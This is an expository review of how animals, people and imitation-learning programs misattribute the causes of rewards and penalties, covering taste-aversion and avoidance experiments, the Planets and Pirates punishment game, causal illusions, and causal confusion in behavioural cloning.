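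Skinner stood by his original observation, and in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* he describes repeating it many times, often in lectures. Pigeons do develop repetitive and useless behaviour when food arrives at fixed times, but his explanation, accidental reinforcement, is less well supported. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews experiments in which pigeons first earned food by pecking a key and then received it whether or not they pecked. Accidental reinforcement should have kept them pecking, but in many cases they nearly stopped. The review concludes that the effects of accidental reinforcement seem to be rare and short-lived. It also reports that chickens fed regardless of what they do mostly scratch and peck the floor, as their wild relatives do when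 they forage.

These pigeons are therefore weak evidence of misattribution. A bird that pecks near the hopper as mealtime approaches may expect food without having learned that pecking produces it.

### Rats that blamed the food

Experiments with poison provide clearer evidence. Riley, Manke and Huang (2022), in *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse*, describe a study in which Rzóska, who worked on rat control, fed rats poison mixed into a food base. Rats that had eaten the mixture once avoided it afterwards, but readily ate the same poison in a new food base. Rzóska concluded that the rats connected their illness with the food base, not the poison.

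The rats blamed the wrong feature, since the food base itself was harmless. Avoiding it protected them only until the poison came in another food.

In the 1950s the psychologist John Garcia and colleagues found a similar error in rats exposed to radiation. Rats that drank from plastic bottles during the exposure later refused water from plastic bottles but drank it from glass ones, which suggested that the plastic had given the water a taste. The researchers then gave rats sweet saccharin water during exposure. After a single pairing, the rats drank far less of it, and the aversion was still evident more than 30 days later, although the saccharin had not made them ill.

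Animals can learn to avoid a taste that was followed by something unpleasant, which psychologists call conditioned taste aversion. Most conditioning requires the two events to occur close together, but rats learned to avoid saccharin even when 75 minutes passed between the taste and the illness. Nakai, Totani and colleagues (2020), in *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion*, cite a study in which a single pairing produced an aversion after a delay of 24 hours. Pond snails can also learn taste aversions, and about 40% stopped responding to sugar as food after a single pairing with a bitter solution.

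A rat has many other experiences in the hours between a meal and an illness, so it could not learn to avoid the food by blaming whatever came last. It narrows the possible causes partly by suspecting new tastes more than familiar ones. If a rat has already drunk something without harm, a later illness produces much less aversion to it, an effect known as latent inhibition. Suspecting new tastes is a sound rule if poisons nearly always cause illness, but it would mislead a rat that ate a familiar food gone bad and a harmless new one on the same day.

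Which cue rats learn to avoid also depends on the type of penalty. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, describes an experiment by Garcia and Robert Koelling that showed this. Thirsty rats drank flavoured water from a tube, and each touch of the tube triggered a light and a sound. One group received X-rays, another drank lithium chloride, a salt that made them ill, and a third received an electric shock two seconds after drinking. The researchers later offered the rats either plain water with the light and sound or flavoured water without them. The rats that had been ill drank less of the flavoured water but were not put off by the light and sound. The rats that had been shocked drank less when the light and sound were present but were not put off by the flavour.

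In training, the taste had always occurred together with the light and sound, so training alone could not show the rats which one predicted the penalty. They must therefore have already been inclined to associate different penalties with different cues. Eelen considers the original paper methodologically weak, but other researchers have replicated the result many times.

### When the assumptions help and when they mislead

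The benefit of such assumptions can be large. If 20 of the 1,000 irrelevant features are tastes, a rat that suspects only tastes has about 10 irrelevant features left to rule out after one illness, instead of 500. If only one taste that day was new, the rat has just one candidate. But a short list helps only if it includes the real cause. Radiation has no taste, so a rat that considers only tastes will wrongly blame one of them when radiation makes it ill.

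Eelen retells a human example from the psychologist Martin Seligman, who ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce and fell ill that night. Seligman could no longer bear the sauce, even after he learned that the illness was flu. He developed no aversion to the steak or the other guests.

Animals also learn from experience which of two paired cues to fear, using episodes in which one cue appears alone. In one type of experiment, a light and a tone come on together before a shock. If the tone sometimes also comes on alone without a shock, animals learn to fear the light more. If the tone alone also brings shocks, they fear the light less, although the light has preceded just as many shocks in both cases.

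Earlier learning can also prevent animals from learning about a new cue. If animals have already learned that a light signals a shock, and a tone is then added to the light, they show no fear of the tone by itself. Psychologists call this blocking. It prevents animals from fearing many irrelevant cues, but it could also make them overlook a new cause that appears alongside an old warning. When shocks are equally likely with and without a signal, animals come to fear the place where they are shocked rather than the signal. This resembles overbroad blame, although the place may be the best predictor they have.

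### Learning more from rarer outcomes

An animal gets few examples of a rare outcome, but it may learn more from each one. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water just over a second after a short tone began. They counted a mouse as having learned when it began to lick reliably after the tone, before the sugar water arrived. The number of trials a mouse needed to learn depended on the time between trials.

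| Time between trials | Average number of trials to learn |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 |

Up to 600 seconds, a tenfold increase in the interval between trials cut the number of trials the mice needed to learn about tenfold, so the total training time hardly changed. Mice with 60 seconds between trials had ten times as many trials in the same period as mice with 600 seconds, but learned no sooner. The rule was less accurate at one hour, where it predicted 1.3 trials and the mice needed 3.6.

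The pattern also held for a penalty. In a test with a cue followed by a shock, some mice received shocks 45 seconds apart and others 135 seconds apart. The 135-second group learned to freeze at the cue after a third as many pairings. The test involved only 15 mice and a threefold difference in spacing, so it provides little evidence about penalties days or months apart.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Mice with 60 seconds between trials learned no faster per trial when they had only six trials a day, so having fewer trials a day did not explain the difference. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after the last trial did not help either.

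How quickly the mice learned depended on the interval between rewards, not between tones. When the researchers rewarded only half of the tones, mice learned after about 45 rewards instead of 94, so they needed about as many tones as before. When only one tone in ten brought sugar, the brain's dopamine response to the tone still appeared after a median of five rewards, although the mice licked less than with regular rewards. This suggests that an animal can learn efficiently about a cause that only sometimes has its effect, but the experiments with occasional outcomes used sugar, not shocks.

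The researchers explain these results with a model that learns by looking back from the outcome. Many learning models start from the cue and adjust their prediction of what will follow. In this model, each reward triggers a check on whether the cue came before it, which updates an estimate of P(cue | reward), the share of rewards that follow the cue. Bayes' rule then turns this into a prediction:

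P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The model updates P(reward) / P(cue) continuously, but P(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives. Both estimates should cover the same period, or the model would combine old information with new. If that period is about ten hours, one reward a minute gives 600 rewards, so each should count for about 1/600 of the estimate. One reward every ten minutes gives 60, so each should count for about 1/60. When rewards are ten times rarer, each therefore needs ten times the weight, which matches what the mice did at intervals up to 600 seconds.

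This model fitted the behaviour better than two established alternatives, which predicted that widely spaced trials would need more total training time. The same laboratory had proposed the model earlier, so tests by other groups would be useful.

Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, also has the animal look back from the outcome, but compares rates instead of probabilities. In Gallistel's example, an animal has spent six quiet hours in a test chamber when a noise comes on, and one second later it receives a shock. The probability of a shock so far is 1 both during the noise and in the chamber, so probabilities don't single out the noise. But the rates differ greatly, with one shock in one second of noise and one in 21,600 seconds in the chamber. The ratio is 21,600, and its base-2 logarithm is 14.4, so the noise carries 14.4 bits of information about when to expect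 a shock. If the animal had spent only ten seconds in the chamber, the ratio would be 10 and the noise would carry about 3.3 bits.

This calculation shows how an animal could reasonably learn from one shock, and why a long quiet period makes the lesson stronger. However, Burke and colleagues argue that theories based on such ratios don't explain the results of their experiment in which only half of the tones were rewarded. Leaving out half of the rewards doubles both the tone time per reward and the total time per reward. The ratio stays the same, so these theories predict that mice will need as many rewards as before, but the mice needed only half as many.

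Neither paper tests what happens when a rare outcome follows an irrelevant cue by chance. It is reasonable to infer that learning heavily from each rare outcome also makes a coincidence more harmful. In Gallistel's example, the noise would carry the same 14.4 bits even if it had nothing to do with the shock. One particular noise would be very unlikely to coincide with the shock, but if 1,000 irrelevant one-second events each occurred once at a random time in those six hours, there would be about a 4.5% chance that at least one fell in the second before the shock.

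The look-back model has a similar weakness. When rewards or penalties are ten times rarer, each coincidence with one shifts the model's estimate ten times as far. Coincidences are also ten times rarer, so the model doesn't learn more false connections on average, but its estimate rests on a tenth as many outcomes and has random errors about three times as large. Safe encounters with the cue can still correct the prediction, because they raise P(cue) and so lower P(reward | cue) or P(penalty | cue), but an animal that avoids the cue misses those encounters.

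### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

Skinner's hopping pigeon eventually stopped because the food no longer came. An animal trying to prevent a shock doesn't get this kind of signal. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, describe an experiment in which Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when they heard a buzzer that had previously come before a shock. The researchers then turned the shock device off for good and kept sounding the buzzer, but the dogs went on jumping for a long time.

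The result challenged an influential theory by the psychologist Orval Mowrer, which held that animals first learn to fear the warning and then keep escaping from it because escape relieves the fear. Under this theory, repeating the buzzer without shocks should have reduced the dogs' fear, and so their jumping. Krypotos and colleagues conclude that fear may sometimes help maintain avoidance but isn't always necessary.

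Part of the explanation may be that the dogs' own behaviour hid the change. No shock follows a jump, whether the jump prevented it or the device is off. A dog that jumps every time the buzzer sounds therefore gets no evidence about which is true, and would have to stay where it is at least once to find out.

The dogs were right to jump at first, and their mistake was to continue when jumping was no longer necessary. An animal can also keep acting on a belief that was wrong from the start. In another standard procedure, a rat receives a shock when it moves from a bright compartment into a dark one, and afterwards it often stays in the light. If the shock had been an accident unrelated to the dark compartment, the rat would be avoiding a harmless place, just as the robot never repeats its harmless left turn.

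Taste aversions can last for similar reasons. Riley and colleagues cite one that was still present 53 weeks after the animals acquired it. Such persistence could reflect either an unusually durable kind of memory or the hot stove effect. Nakai and colleagues report that when researchers make animals drink the liquid they have been avoiding, the aversion fades about as quickly as other learned associations, which favours the hot stove effect.

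## Human experiments: rare severe against frequent mild punishment

In the most direct experiments on this subject, people play a computer game and say after every round what they believe causes the penalties. Some players face rare severe losses and others face frequent mild ones, with the same expected loss. Animals can't report which cause they blame, so researchers have to infer it from their behaviour.

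### The Planets and Pirates game

*Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* introduced the game, called Planets and Pirates, in 2021 after related work with rodents. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, then used it in three online experiments with psychology students. The game has four stages:

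1. The player sees two planets and earns points by clicking on them. A click starts a two-second countdown, which ends in 100 points half of the time. Both countdowns can run at once, so clicking on the planets in turn earns the most. This stage lasts for two rounds of three minutes.
2. The game warns of pirates but doesn't say what attracts them. For the next three rounds, clicks on one planet sometimes bring a ship that takes a share of the player's points six seconds later. Clicks on the other planet bring a different ship equally often, and it passes harmlessly. Both planets pay as before.
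3. The game tells the player, in words and a diagram, which planet has been attracting the pirates. The player must answer questions about this correctly before continuing.
4. The player has one last round under the same rules.

After each round, players use sliders to rate how they feel about each planet, ship and outcome, and to estimate how often each planet or ship leads to an attack. Players can buy a shield against an attack, but only for half of the ships.

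Once the pirates arrive, the best strategy is usually to click only on the safe planet. It can be hard to tell which planet is safe, because a player who alternates between the two has recently clicked on both whenever a ship appears, which nearly confounds the two actions. A player can separate them with a simple intervention, clicking on only one planet for a while and watching which ships still come. If 40% of clicks bring a ship, six clicks on one planet have a 95% chance of producing at least one. If only 10% do, reaching the same chance takes 29 clicks.

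### Rare severe losses teach less

The first experiment had 167 players. Each click had a 20% chance of bringing a ship, and an attack took 20% of the player's points. Varying the delay between the click and the ship from zero to three seconds made no detectable difference.

A clustering program sorted the players into three groups by how they divided their clicks in the last round before the explanation and in the round after it. The "sensitive" group, with 34 players, learned from experience to avoid the punished planet. The "unaware" group, with 92, avoided it only after the game told them the cause. The "compulsive" group, with 41, hardly changed their behavior even then. Here "compulsive" describes only persistence, whatever its cause.

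In the second experiment, with 143 players, the chance of a ship was 10%, 20% or 40%. Players avoided the punished planet more when ships were more frequent. But frequent attacks also took more points in total, so these players had more reason to avoid the planet.

The third experiment removed this difference. Of its 94 players, 41 had a 10% chance of a ship and lost 40% of their points in an attack, while 53 had a 40% chance and lost 10%. The expected loss per click on the punished planet was 4% of the player's points in both conditions. For a player with 5,000 points, a click there loses 200 points on average and earns 50. Players who faced frequent mild losses still avoided that planet more than those who faced rare severe ones.

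The total losses in the two conditions are not exactly matched. Four losses of 10% leave a player with 66% of their points, while a single loss of 40% leaves 60%. Only one ship can be on the screen at a time, which also limits the number of attacks when ships are frequent. Players with rare severe losses therefore had slightly more to gain from avoiding the punished planet, but they avoided it less.

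In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (2025), Zeng, Park and colleagues repeated this comparison with 267 adults from 24 countries and found the same effect. Their clustering again produced three groups: 70 people who learned from experience, 126 who changed once they knew the cause, and 71 who hardly changed. The two papers' totals and test statistics imply the following numbers in each condition.

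| Experiment and penalty | Players | Learned from experience | Changed once told | Hardly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 10% chance of losing 40% | 41 | 8 | 19 | 14 |
| 2023, 40% chance of losing 10% | 53 | 25 | 20 | 8 |
| 2025, 10% chance of losing 40% | 133 | 18 | 71 | 44 |
| 2025, 40% chance of losing 10% | 134 | 52 | 55 | 27 |

Across both experiments, 15% of players learned from rare severe losses by experience alone, compared with 41% for frequent mild losses. Players were randomly assigned to conditions, so this large difference cannot be due to the kinds of people in each.

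Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues also conclude that rare punishment makes people resistant to a later explanation, an effect they call a punishment trap. The table supports this only weakly. Among players who had not learned from experience, 39% hardly changed after the explanation when losses were rare, compared with 32% when they were frequent, a gap that could easily be chance. The two conditions still differed after the explanation mostly because fewer players in the rare condition had already learned before it.

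*Early contingency information enhances human punishment sensitivity* further supports the idea of a trap. In that experiment, 195 people learned what caused their losses either before or after experiencing them. Learning it early increased avoidance when losses were frequent, but not when they were rare.

### What the players had and had not learned

Players in all three groups disliked losing points and soon came to dislike the pirate ship more than the harmless one. They knew, at least roughly, that the pirate ship led to the attack. Before the explanation, though, only the players who learned from experience knew which planet brought that ship. The others blamed the two planets about equally.

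These beliefs were wrong but consistent with one another. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues multiplied each player's estimate of how often a planet brought a ship by the player's estimate of how often that ship attacked. The results closely matched the players' own ratings of how often the planet led to an attack. Players who misjudged how often a planet brought a ship were therefore reasoning sensibly from that mistaken estimate.

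People might also continue with a punished action because they like the reward more than most people do, or because they don't mind the loss. Zeng and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how much they disliked attacks, and only a small one in how much they liked rewards.

Another possible explanation is habit, in which a person acts without attending to the consequences. *Why don't some of us learn from punishment?*, an article about the research, explains that the researchers had wondered whether some players were losing control of their behaviour. To test this, Zeng and colleagues asked players after each round how they had divided their clicks and which division would have earned the most. A player acting from habit might misremember how they had divided their clicks, or admit that a different division would have earned more. In all three groups, both answers closely matched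 what the players had done. Those who kept clicking on the punished planet knew that they were doing so and thought it was a good strategy.

The players who hardly changed after the explanation are harder to understand. They had passed the quiz, yet many still blamed the safe planet for some attacks. Others corrected their beliefs without changing their strategy. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a failure to integrate knowledge with action.

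The rules of the game suggest a more ordinary explanation. Attacks took a share of the player's points, so a player with few points had little to lose. Below about 1,250 points, a click on the punished planet earned more on average than the 4% it lost. A player who kept clicking on both planets would therefore lose points while their total was high and gain them once it was low, and could easily conclude that the strategy was working. They would not see how many points they could have earned by clicking only on the safe planet.

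One result fits this explanation. Among players with a 20% chance of a ship, those who later ignored what the game told them had gained an average of 272 points in the round before they were told, while those who later acted on it had lost an average of 315. But this difference accounted for only about 5% of the variation between the groups. Some players may also have doubted what they were told, since they could pass the quiz by repeating it without believing it.

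Zeng and colleagues invited their players back after six months, and 128 provided usable data. The colours and positions of the planets were random again, so remembering the earlier answer helped little. Most players fell into the same group as before. A player's original group predicted their later group better than questionnaires about habits, drinking and mental flexibility did, although it left most of the variation unexplained.

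### How far the results reach

The three groups need to be interpreted with some caution because the clustering program used only two numbers per player, the share of clicks on the punished planet before and after the explanation. The program put players in the "compulsive" group because they ignored the explanation, so their ignoring it is not a separate finding. The difference between rare and frequent losses is more reliable because it also appears in the players' average behaviour without clustering.

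In *Assessing Punishment Sensitivity with a Novel Conditioned Punishment Task*, Mrkonja, Marchant and colleagues (2026) independently found the same three profiles. In their sample of 188 people, the profiles were not significantly associated with obsessive-compulsive behaviour, alcohol use, depression or anxiety.

The original experiments also excluded nearly half of the 775 students who took part. The remaining 404 met the researchers' standards for attention, which included two trick questions and limits on how quickly or slowly people could answer. Such checks remove careless players, but they also limit the results to the more attentive students.

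The stakes were also low. Players risked only points, which gave them a chance of a small prize, and the game always continued after a loss. Losing 40% of their points was severe only compared with losing 10%. In UNSW's *Knowing better, doing worse* (2025), a university article about the research, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel cautions that real life is far more complex than the game but notes similar patterns in gambling.

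The students clicked fast enough that even the "rare" attacks, with a 10% chance per click, probably happened a dozen or more times over three rounds. An agent that has received only one or two penalties has much less evidence than these players had. It may also have many more than two actions to choose between, so the game probably understates the difficulty such an agent faces.

These results can be reconciled with the experiments in which Burke and colleagues found that mice learned more from each shock when the shocks were further apart. Those experiments varied the time between shocks that always followed the same cue, whereas the game varied how reliably an action brought the penalty. A player in the rare condition made about nine harmless clicks on the punished planet for each one that brought a ship, and was also clicking on a rival planet. Giving more weight to each attack would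 not have helped that player work out which planet to blame. Long gaps between penalties could therefore help learning even though an unreliable link between action and penalty harms it.

### Seeing causes where there are none

In Planets and Pirates, one of the two actions causes the losses. Other experiments examine what people believe when nothing they do affects the outcome.

People seldom develop rituals as readily as Skinner thought his pigeons did. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which Ono gave 20 students three levers and delivered rewards at fixed or varying intervals, regardless of what the students did. Only three students developed a consistent superstition. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also point out that people make up rules and follow them, so even a genuine ritual might come from a person's theory about the task rather than from accidental reward.

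Experiments that ask for a judgement often do find false beliefs. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review 20 years of such studies. Typically, a participant sees the records of 40 or 50 imaginary patients, some of whom took a drug and some of whom recovered, and then rates how well the drug works. The usual standard for a correct answer is

Δp = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug)

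If 80 out of 100 patients recover with the drug and 80 out of 100 recover without it, Δp is zero and the data give no reason to think the drug works. Yet people often rate such a drug as effective. The illusion is stronger when recovery is common and when many patients take the drug, because both increase the number of patients who take the drug and recover. If drug use and recovery each occur in 80% of cases, they coincide in 64%, compared with only 4% if each occurs in 20%.

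On this account, people should seldom blame a harmless action for a rare penalty, since the two will seldom coincide. But a rare penalty can encourage the false belief that some action prevents it. If an accident happens on one day in 100 regardless, a lucky charm carried every day will seem to work 99% of the time. The person carrying it has no days without the charm to compare, so they can't calculate Δp.

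In an experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues, which Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, some participants tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen. It appeared every six seconds or every six minutes, whatever they did. Those who saw it every six minutes reported more control over it and more confidence that they had found a way to stop it. These were the participants' own ratings, and the researchers did not show that anyone had adopted a ritual.

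Matute and colleagues distinguish the belief that an action prevents misfortune, such as touching wood, from the belief that an action brings bad luck, such as sitting in row 13 of an aeroplane. People who touch wood do it as often as they can, so they should try doing it less and see whether anything changes. People who think row 13 is unlucky already avoid it, so they should sit there more often.

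The limited direct evidence for this advice comes from an experiment in which 20 students tried to keep a screen black by pressing a key that did nothing. Researchers told half of them that the key might be faulty and that they should press it about half of the time. This advice had reduced false beliefs about good outcomes in other studies, but here it increased false beliefs. The students who received it rated their control at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 23 for the others. However, the question was about preventing flashes, not causing them. A better reason to sit in row 13 is that only safe exposures can show that a suspected cause is harmless, and a person who avoids the row has none.

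A false belief can also lead people to underestimate a real cause. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants first saw patients take drug A, which had no effect. One group saw many patients take it and came to believe strongly that it worked, while the other saw few and believed this only weakly. Both groups then saw patients recover more often when they took drug A together with drug B, which did work. The group with the stronger belief in drug A rated drug B less effective than the other group did. This resembles blocking in animals, except that the earlier belief was false and the outcome was good.

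### Poor judgement or a readiness to claim responsibility

A person may wrongly say "I caused that" because they can't tell which events they caused, or because they tend to say so when in doubt. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024) separated these possibilities using signal detection theory, which measures accuracy and bias independently.

In one experiment, 371 students clicked on a yellow circle and then gained 10 points, lost 10 points or saw no change. The click triggered the result on half of the trials, and the result came regardless of the click on the other half. The students then chose between "I did it" and "I didn't do it", and learned whether they were right.

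Suppose one student says "I did it" on 80% of the trials where that is true and on 20% of the trials where it is false. Another student's rates are 90% and 30%. Both are right 80% of the time, but the second is more inclined to claim responsibility. The measure of bias is half the logarithm of the product of the odds of saying "I did it" on the two types of trial. For the first student, the product is 4 × ¼ = 1, so the bias is zero. For the second, it is 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9, so the bias is positive.

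By the second half of the session, the students were correct about 80% of the time, similar to pigeons in an earlier experiment by Killeen. They were biased towards answering "I did it", more so after gains than after losses. Their ability to tell whether they had caused the outcome did not differ reliably between gains and losses.

This suggests that people may sometimes fail to learn from a penalty because they are reluctant to accept blame, even when they have the evidence. But the difference was small, and losses were as common as gains, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when losses are rare. Students who clicked more during the trials where clicking had no effect were more likely to say they had caused the results, as one would expect if coincidences mislead people.

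### Punishment as a message

Attacks in the game follow a fixed rule, but in ordinary life a penalty often comes from a person who chose to impose it. Someone who sees the punishment could conclude either that the act was wrong or that the punisher is unfair.

*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) models how people weigh these explanations. Observers in the model assume that a punisher considers their own gain or loss, the harm to the person punished, and whether the punishment is in proportion to the wrong. The observers then infer the beliefs and motives that would best explain the punishment. They use Bayes' rule to revise their views of the act and the punisher together, so what they learn about one depends on what they already think about the other.

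In their first experiment, 358 people read about imaginary societies in which an authority catches somebody doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and then does nothing, punishes mildly or punishes harshly. When participants knew that the authority cared about justice but didn't know whether daxing was wrong, punishment convinced them that it was, and harsh punishment did so more than mild punishment. When the description said that the authority did not particularly care about justice, punishment affected that belief only about half as much.

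When participants already believed that daxing was harmless, punishment did little to change that belief. They concluded instead that the authority was unjust or biased against the person punished. An authority also lost credibility when it ignored an act that participants thought was wrong, because they suspected it of favouring the offender.

Two further experiments, with 535 and 361 people, varied the authority's relationship with the offender and what the authority stood to gain. Participants who were unsure about the act learned more from punishment by the offender's ally than from punishment by a competitor, since an ally has less reason to punish without good cause. They also saw an authority as less selfish when punishing went against its interests. Radkani and colleagues fitted their model to the first experiment and used it to predict the other two. The changes it predicted in beliefs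 about the act correlated at 0.87 with the actual changes, compared with about 0.70 for simpler models based only on the drawbacks and benefits of the punishment.

More punishment does not necessarily settle a disagreement. In a fourth experiment, participants saw an authority harshly punish four people for daxing on successive days. Those who began unsure about daxing but trusted the authority ended up agreeing with those who already thought it was wrong. Those who began by thinking it was harmless remained about two points away from them on a seven-point scale. The groups that began with opposing views of daxing also came to disagree about the authority, though neither had a firm view of it at the start.

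These participants read about punishments in invented societies and always knew which act the authority was punishing. Players of Planets and Pirates, by contrast, knew that they were losing points but not which action was responsible. A person who receives a rare penalty from somebody else may have to work out both which action caused it and whether the punisher is fair. If they decide that the punisher is unfair, they have little reason to look for a mistake of their own.

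## Imitation learners that copy the wrong cue

Players of Planets and Pirates lost points when they chose badly, but a program that learns by imitation usually receives no rewards or penalties. It has only recordings of what an expert saw and did, and must work out which parts of the scene the expert was responding to. It may predict the expert's actions almost perfectly even if it picks the wrong parts.

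Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. A neural network is trained on recordings of an expert, which pair each observation with the action the expert took, and it learns to predict the action from the observation. Developers usually hold back some recordings and test the predictions on those.

This test can miss serious errors, because every observation in it comes from a situation that the expert got into. When the clone acts, its own actions determine what it observes next. One mistake can lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more mistakes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard bound: a clone with an error rate of ε in the test makes at most T²ε errors, on average, in an episode of T steps. For an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which allows the clone to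 err at every step. If mistakes never led to further mistakes, the expected number would be 1.

### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models trained to imitate the same driver. Model A receives images of the road and the dashboard, while model B receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only B drives well, because A has learned to brake only when the light is already on.

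The test can miss this. Suppose, as a rough example, that the recordings have ten frames per second and the driver brakes once a minute for five seconds. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops. The rule "brake when the light is on" is then wrong on only two frames out of 600, so it is 99.7% accurate. A clone that watched for pedestrians but misjudged 1% of frames would score lower. But one of the rule's two errors is on the frame where braking has to start. A clone that follows the rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

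The light predicts braking so well because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, one arrow runs from the previous braking to the light. Another runs from the previous braking to the present action, because braking changes the car's speed and position. The pedestrian who made the driver brake is also usually still in the road. But no arrow runs from the light to the present action, so switching the light on by hand would not affect whether the driver brakes. In Pearl's notation, P(brake | light) is high, while P(brake | do(light)) equals P(brake).

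### Better predictions, worse driving

To test for this problem, de Haan and colleagues trained clones on the same demonstrations with and without access to the previous action. They used five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added either the previous action or random noise to the numbers that the clone received. In the Atari games, they either printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen or left the screen unchanged.

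All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the clones that couldn't see the previous action approached the expert's score, while those that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone that could see the previous action made better predictions but scored lower when it played, which is the typical sign of causal confusion in a clone.

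Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) had found the same combination in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. Their clones learned from 2.5 million frames and saw the view through the windscreen and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed the car's own recent path. The game took over whenever a car got stuck for 30 seconds, and each takeover counted as an intervention.

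| Top of the plan | Recent path shown | Prediction error | Average distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Showing the path improved predictions but increased collisions by a factor of about two or more. Collision rates varied widely between runs, but the pattern was the same for both versions of the plan. Wang and colleagues attributed the extra collisions to overfitting: the clones had fitted the expert's recordings too closely. De Haan and colleagues cite the result as strong evidence of causal confusion.

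### Searching for the right features

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training the clone on every possible set of relevant features and then testing which set is right. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, or about a billion for 30 features. The researchers train a single network for all the sets. It receives the scene with some features blanked out, along with a list of those that remain. Because the blanks change at random during training, the finished network contains a policy for every set.

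One way to find the right set of features is to run the policies. The program picks a set, plays an episode using only those features, and records the total reward. It then estimates how much each feature adds to the reward and favours the useful ones in later episodes. This requires 30 estimates, one per feature, instead of a score for each of the billion possible sets.

In MountainCar and Hopper, this search identified the correct features after tens of episodes. An alternative method, which trains a policy to behave indistinguishably from the expert, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. The search also improved the scores in all three Atari games, and in Pong and UpNDown it fully removed the disadvantage of having the symbol on the screen.

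The other way is to find the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and favour the sets whose policies match the answers. With few questions, this improved scores in MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger, an established method that asks the expert about situations the clone gets into, needed hundreds of questions in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper for similar scores. But expert queries failed in the Atari games, perhaps because policies that agree more with the expert don't always score higher.

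Both versions need features that are already separate. If one input mixes the car's position with its previous action, blanking it removes both. Mixing MountainCar's inputs this way lowered the score after 30 test episodes from −137 to −145 and the score after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165. Images don't come with separate features, so for the games the researchers first trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, each ideally describing one aspect of the scene. A person could also mark the relevant features.

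Running the policies can also be dangerous, because some of them ignore features that matter. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road the car being tested might ignore pedestrians.

### Too little data or a hidden cause

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation because the clones in these experiments could observe everything the expert responded to, so the data contained no true confounder. When the road looks the same, the driver is equally likely to brake whether the light is on or off. A clone with unlimited data on every combination of road and light would therefore learn to ignore the light. On this account, clones fail because they have too little data or a network that cannot represent the expert's policy, and because their mistakes affect what they see next. When they repeated the experiments with stronger optimisation and different networks, ordinary cloning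 gave reasonable results.

The brake-light numbers are compatible with this view. The light and the braking almost always occur together, differing in only two frames per stop. Like the robot that seldom meets a wet floor without a red sign, the clone can learn the difference, but only from rare cases. The dispute matters more for the remedy, since on Spencer and colleagues' account enough of the right data would solve the problem without a search for causes.

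More data doesn't help if the recordings leave out something that affected both the observation and the action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the craft left and also turns its next recorded heading left. A clone trained on recordings that omit the wind may learn to turn further left when the craft is already on the left.

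Their solution uses the craft's position a moment earlier, which the latest gust had not yet affected. One version trains an ordinary clone, places it at that earlier position in a simulator, and lets it make the next move. The resulting position doesn't reflect the recorded gust. A second clone then learns to predict the recorded action from this simulated position. The gust now affects only the action, so it averages out over many examples. This method and a version without a simulator both did better than ordinary cloning in three simulated tasks. Both become less reliable when gusts last longer, because they must use older positions, which are less informative about the present one.

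*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) returned to visible cues such as the brake light. Its method needs neither rewards nor expert queries, but it requires starting each demonstration from a random state. At the first step there is no earlier action for the light to reflect, so the light is unrelated to the starting state. A feature that guides the expert must be related to the starting state, so the method removes features that show no such relation.

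In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the method correctly removed a coloured square that showed the previous action. The clone then did almost as well as one for which the researchers had covered the square by hand. In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, the method helped less, probably because the features were not fully separate.

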